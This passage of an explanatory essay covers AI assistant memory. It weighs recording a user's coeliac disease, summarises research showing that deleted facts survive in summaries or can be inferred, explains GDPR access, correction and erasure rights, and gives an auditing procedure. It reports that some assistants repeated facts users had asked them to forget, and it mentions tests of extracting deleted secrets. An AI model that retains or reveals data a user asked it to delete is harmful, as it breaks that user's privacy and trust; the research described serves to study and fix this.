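But a selective record can do harm too. Mayer-Schönberger wanted people to decide what to forget. When software drops half a sentence, nobody has made that decision, and the remaining entries still shape the answers. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't always favour secrecy either, since its test is whether information flows appropriately. A hospital that doesn't tell its kitchen about a patient's allergy also breaks the norms of the setting.

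### Testing both sides on one diagnosis

The case for forgetting the architect's coeliac disease is weak, because the disease is lifelong and the fact won't go out of date. Omitting it can also cause concrete harm, as the rice dish with soy sauce showed. Anthropic uses a similar case, a gluten allergy and weekly recipes, to explain why someone might turn on sensitive topics.

Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on where the fact is used. She mentioned the disease while asking about food, so using it for recipes and restaurants fits the setting, but mentioning it in an email to a client doesn't. She could keep the fact in a separate Claude project for meals, whose memory other projects don't use, but Claude might then miss it when she asks about São Paulo's bakeries in an ordinary chat. Coeliac disease also runs in families, so the entry is weak evidence that Clara is at risk.

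On balance, the assistant should record the fact, but perhaps without naming the disease. "Eats no gluten, including traces and soy sauce" is enough for choosing a meal and reveals a little less, although a careful reader could guess the diagnosis.

Clara's tests, by contrast, are better left unrecorded because they are temporary, uncertain and her own business. The instruction "Before planning a family trip, check what everyone can manage" would prevent the hiking holiday without recording that she had any tests.

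### Why deleting an entry may not remove the fact

Users may find it hard to remove something from the record. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three live products. ChatGPT repeated a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot did the same even after the user had also deleted the fact from its saved memories, because the original chat was still there. In Gemini, after the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, anyone could still work out where the user lived from the remaining replies. These single cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

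Deleting a message can leave its contents in summaries. In 50 test histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original message containing a secret, but the assistant could still reveal about 20 percent of the secrets from summaries, about the same share as before the deletion. Once they also cleaned, rewrote or deleted the affected summaries, the assistant revealed none.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) recovered a deleted secret with a single question in about two thirds of cases. Its summaries copied the original text word for word, which made the secret likely to survive deletion. But guessing can't explain the result, because matched assistants that had never received the secret never produced it in the same test.

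A fact can also be inferred after every copy of it is deleted. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary remarks that together gave each secret away. After the researchers deleted every message that stated a secret, a system that searched single messages still answered 57 to 60 percent of questions about the secrets. When the same models received the surviving clues directly, they answered 96 to 99 percent. The researchers planted those clues, so real secrets may leave fewer. Still, if the architect deletes the message about her disease, months of questions about gluten-free flour would give it away.

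These studies were all about privacy, but they give an auditor another reason not to treat a missing entry as proof of a gap.

Deleting thoroughly can create new gaps. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested memories that models had written from LoCoMo conversations. After ordinary deletion, a thief with all the files could recover 70 of 71 secrets. Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on everything the model read while writing it. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory based on it unreadable, and the thief then recovered nothing.

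The price is that harmless memories disappear too. If a user deletes a share *p* of her messages at random, a memory that the model wrote after reading *f* messages survives with a probability of about:

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1 percent of messages are deleted, a memory based on four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37 percent chance. In the experiment, deleting 1 percent of messages destroyed 73.0 percent of memories when the model had summarized whole sessions, but 3.8 percent when it had worked from four messages at a time. Software can recreate the lost memories from the remaining messages, but this requires another model call for each affected session or group of messages.

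Current systems rarely get the balance right. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. To pass, a system had to have stored the information, remove it, keep unrelated memories, be able to learn similar facts later, and resist attempts to extract what it had deleted. No system passed on more than about two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). The standard is strict, but some failures left the information recoverable and others deleted far too much.

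For now, users have to delete each copy themselves. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that these are separate operations, and that OpenAI is less clear about how deletion affects information derived from the original.

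### What European law lets a user demand

The architect lives in Chicago, where the GDPR would not normally protect her. If she moved to Lisbon, she would gain three useful rights under its Chapter III.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her data and to know why a company is processing it, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it. Anthropic says its data exports include all memory entries, so she could start there. Article 16 lets her correct inaccurate data and have "incomplete personal data completed", if necessary by adding a statement of her own. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that she has withdrawn and has no other legal basis. This right has exceptions, including for data the company needs for legal claims. The company normally has a month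 to respond to these requests and can extend this by two more. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so she should check the current text first.

Article 16 comes closest to a right to have a gap filled, but that right depends on what the data are for. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says the same about the identical British provision. If a company keeps the architect's food preferences to suggest meals, she could argue that the record is incomplete if it omits her need to avoid gluten. She would have a much weaker case for making Anthropic store her immigration status, which it deliberately excludes. Both arguments are inferences from the article's wording.

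The rights are less certain for information that software inferred, such as a taste for rice that Claude worked out from her recipes. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, read the provisions closely and concluded:

| Right | Data she supplied | Inferred data | Profiles and categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Correction and completion (Article 16) | Yes | No | No |
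| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | Yes | No |

Other readings go further. According to Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests*, European regulators hold that the right of access covers data a company has observed or derived. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) argues that people can use Article 16 to challenge inaccurate inferences. Custers co-wrote both articles, which suggests how unsettled the point is.

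Article 15(1)(h) also requires companies to explain the logic of certain automated decisions. According to Lexxion, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to someone's data, for instance to produce a credit profile. A restaurant suggestion is probably not that kind of decision, so the architect couldn't rely on this provision to learn why Claude left something out.

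If Clara lived in Lisbon, she would also have rights over data about her. But Anthropic would have to find her in someone else's account, where she might appear only as "user's sister". Under Article 15(4), giving her a copy also must not harm the rights of others, including the architect.

### When to repair a gap

A user can leave a missing fact out of the assistant's memory if she doesn't mind being asked for it each time. If she could be hurt when the assistant fails to ask, or she is tired of explaining, she should add the shortest statement that would correct the answer, with a date if the fact may change. If the fact concerns somebody else, she should get that person's agreement or record only what the task requires.

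An auditor needs a stricter rule, because the record belongs to someone else:

1. Ask the user whether she left the fact out on purpose, and if she did, don't recommend adding it. In workplace accounts this is the only way to find out, because Anthropic doesn't log individual members' edits to memory.
2. Add the fact in a test. If the answers improve by no more than they vary between identical runs, report the gap without recommending a repair.
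3. If they do improve, find the step at which the fact dropped out, and recommend the repair there that stores the least new information.
4. After the repair, repeat the test with related and unrelated questions, and check that the user can still delete the fact along with everything derived from it.
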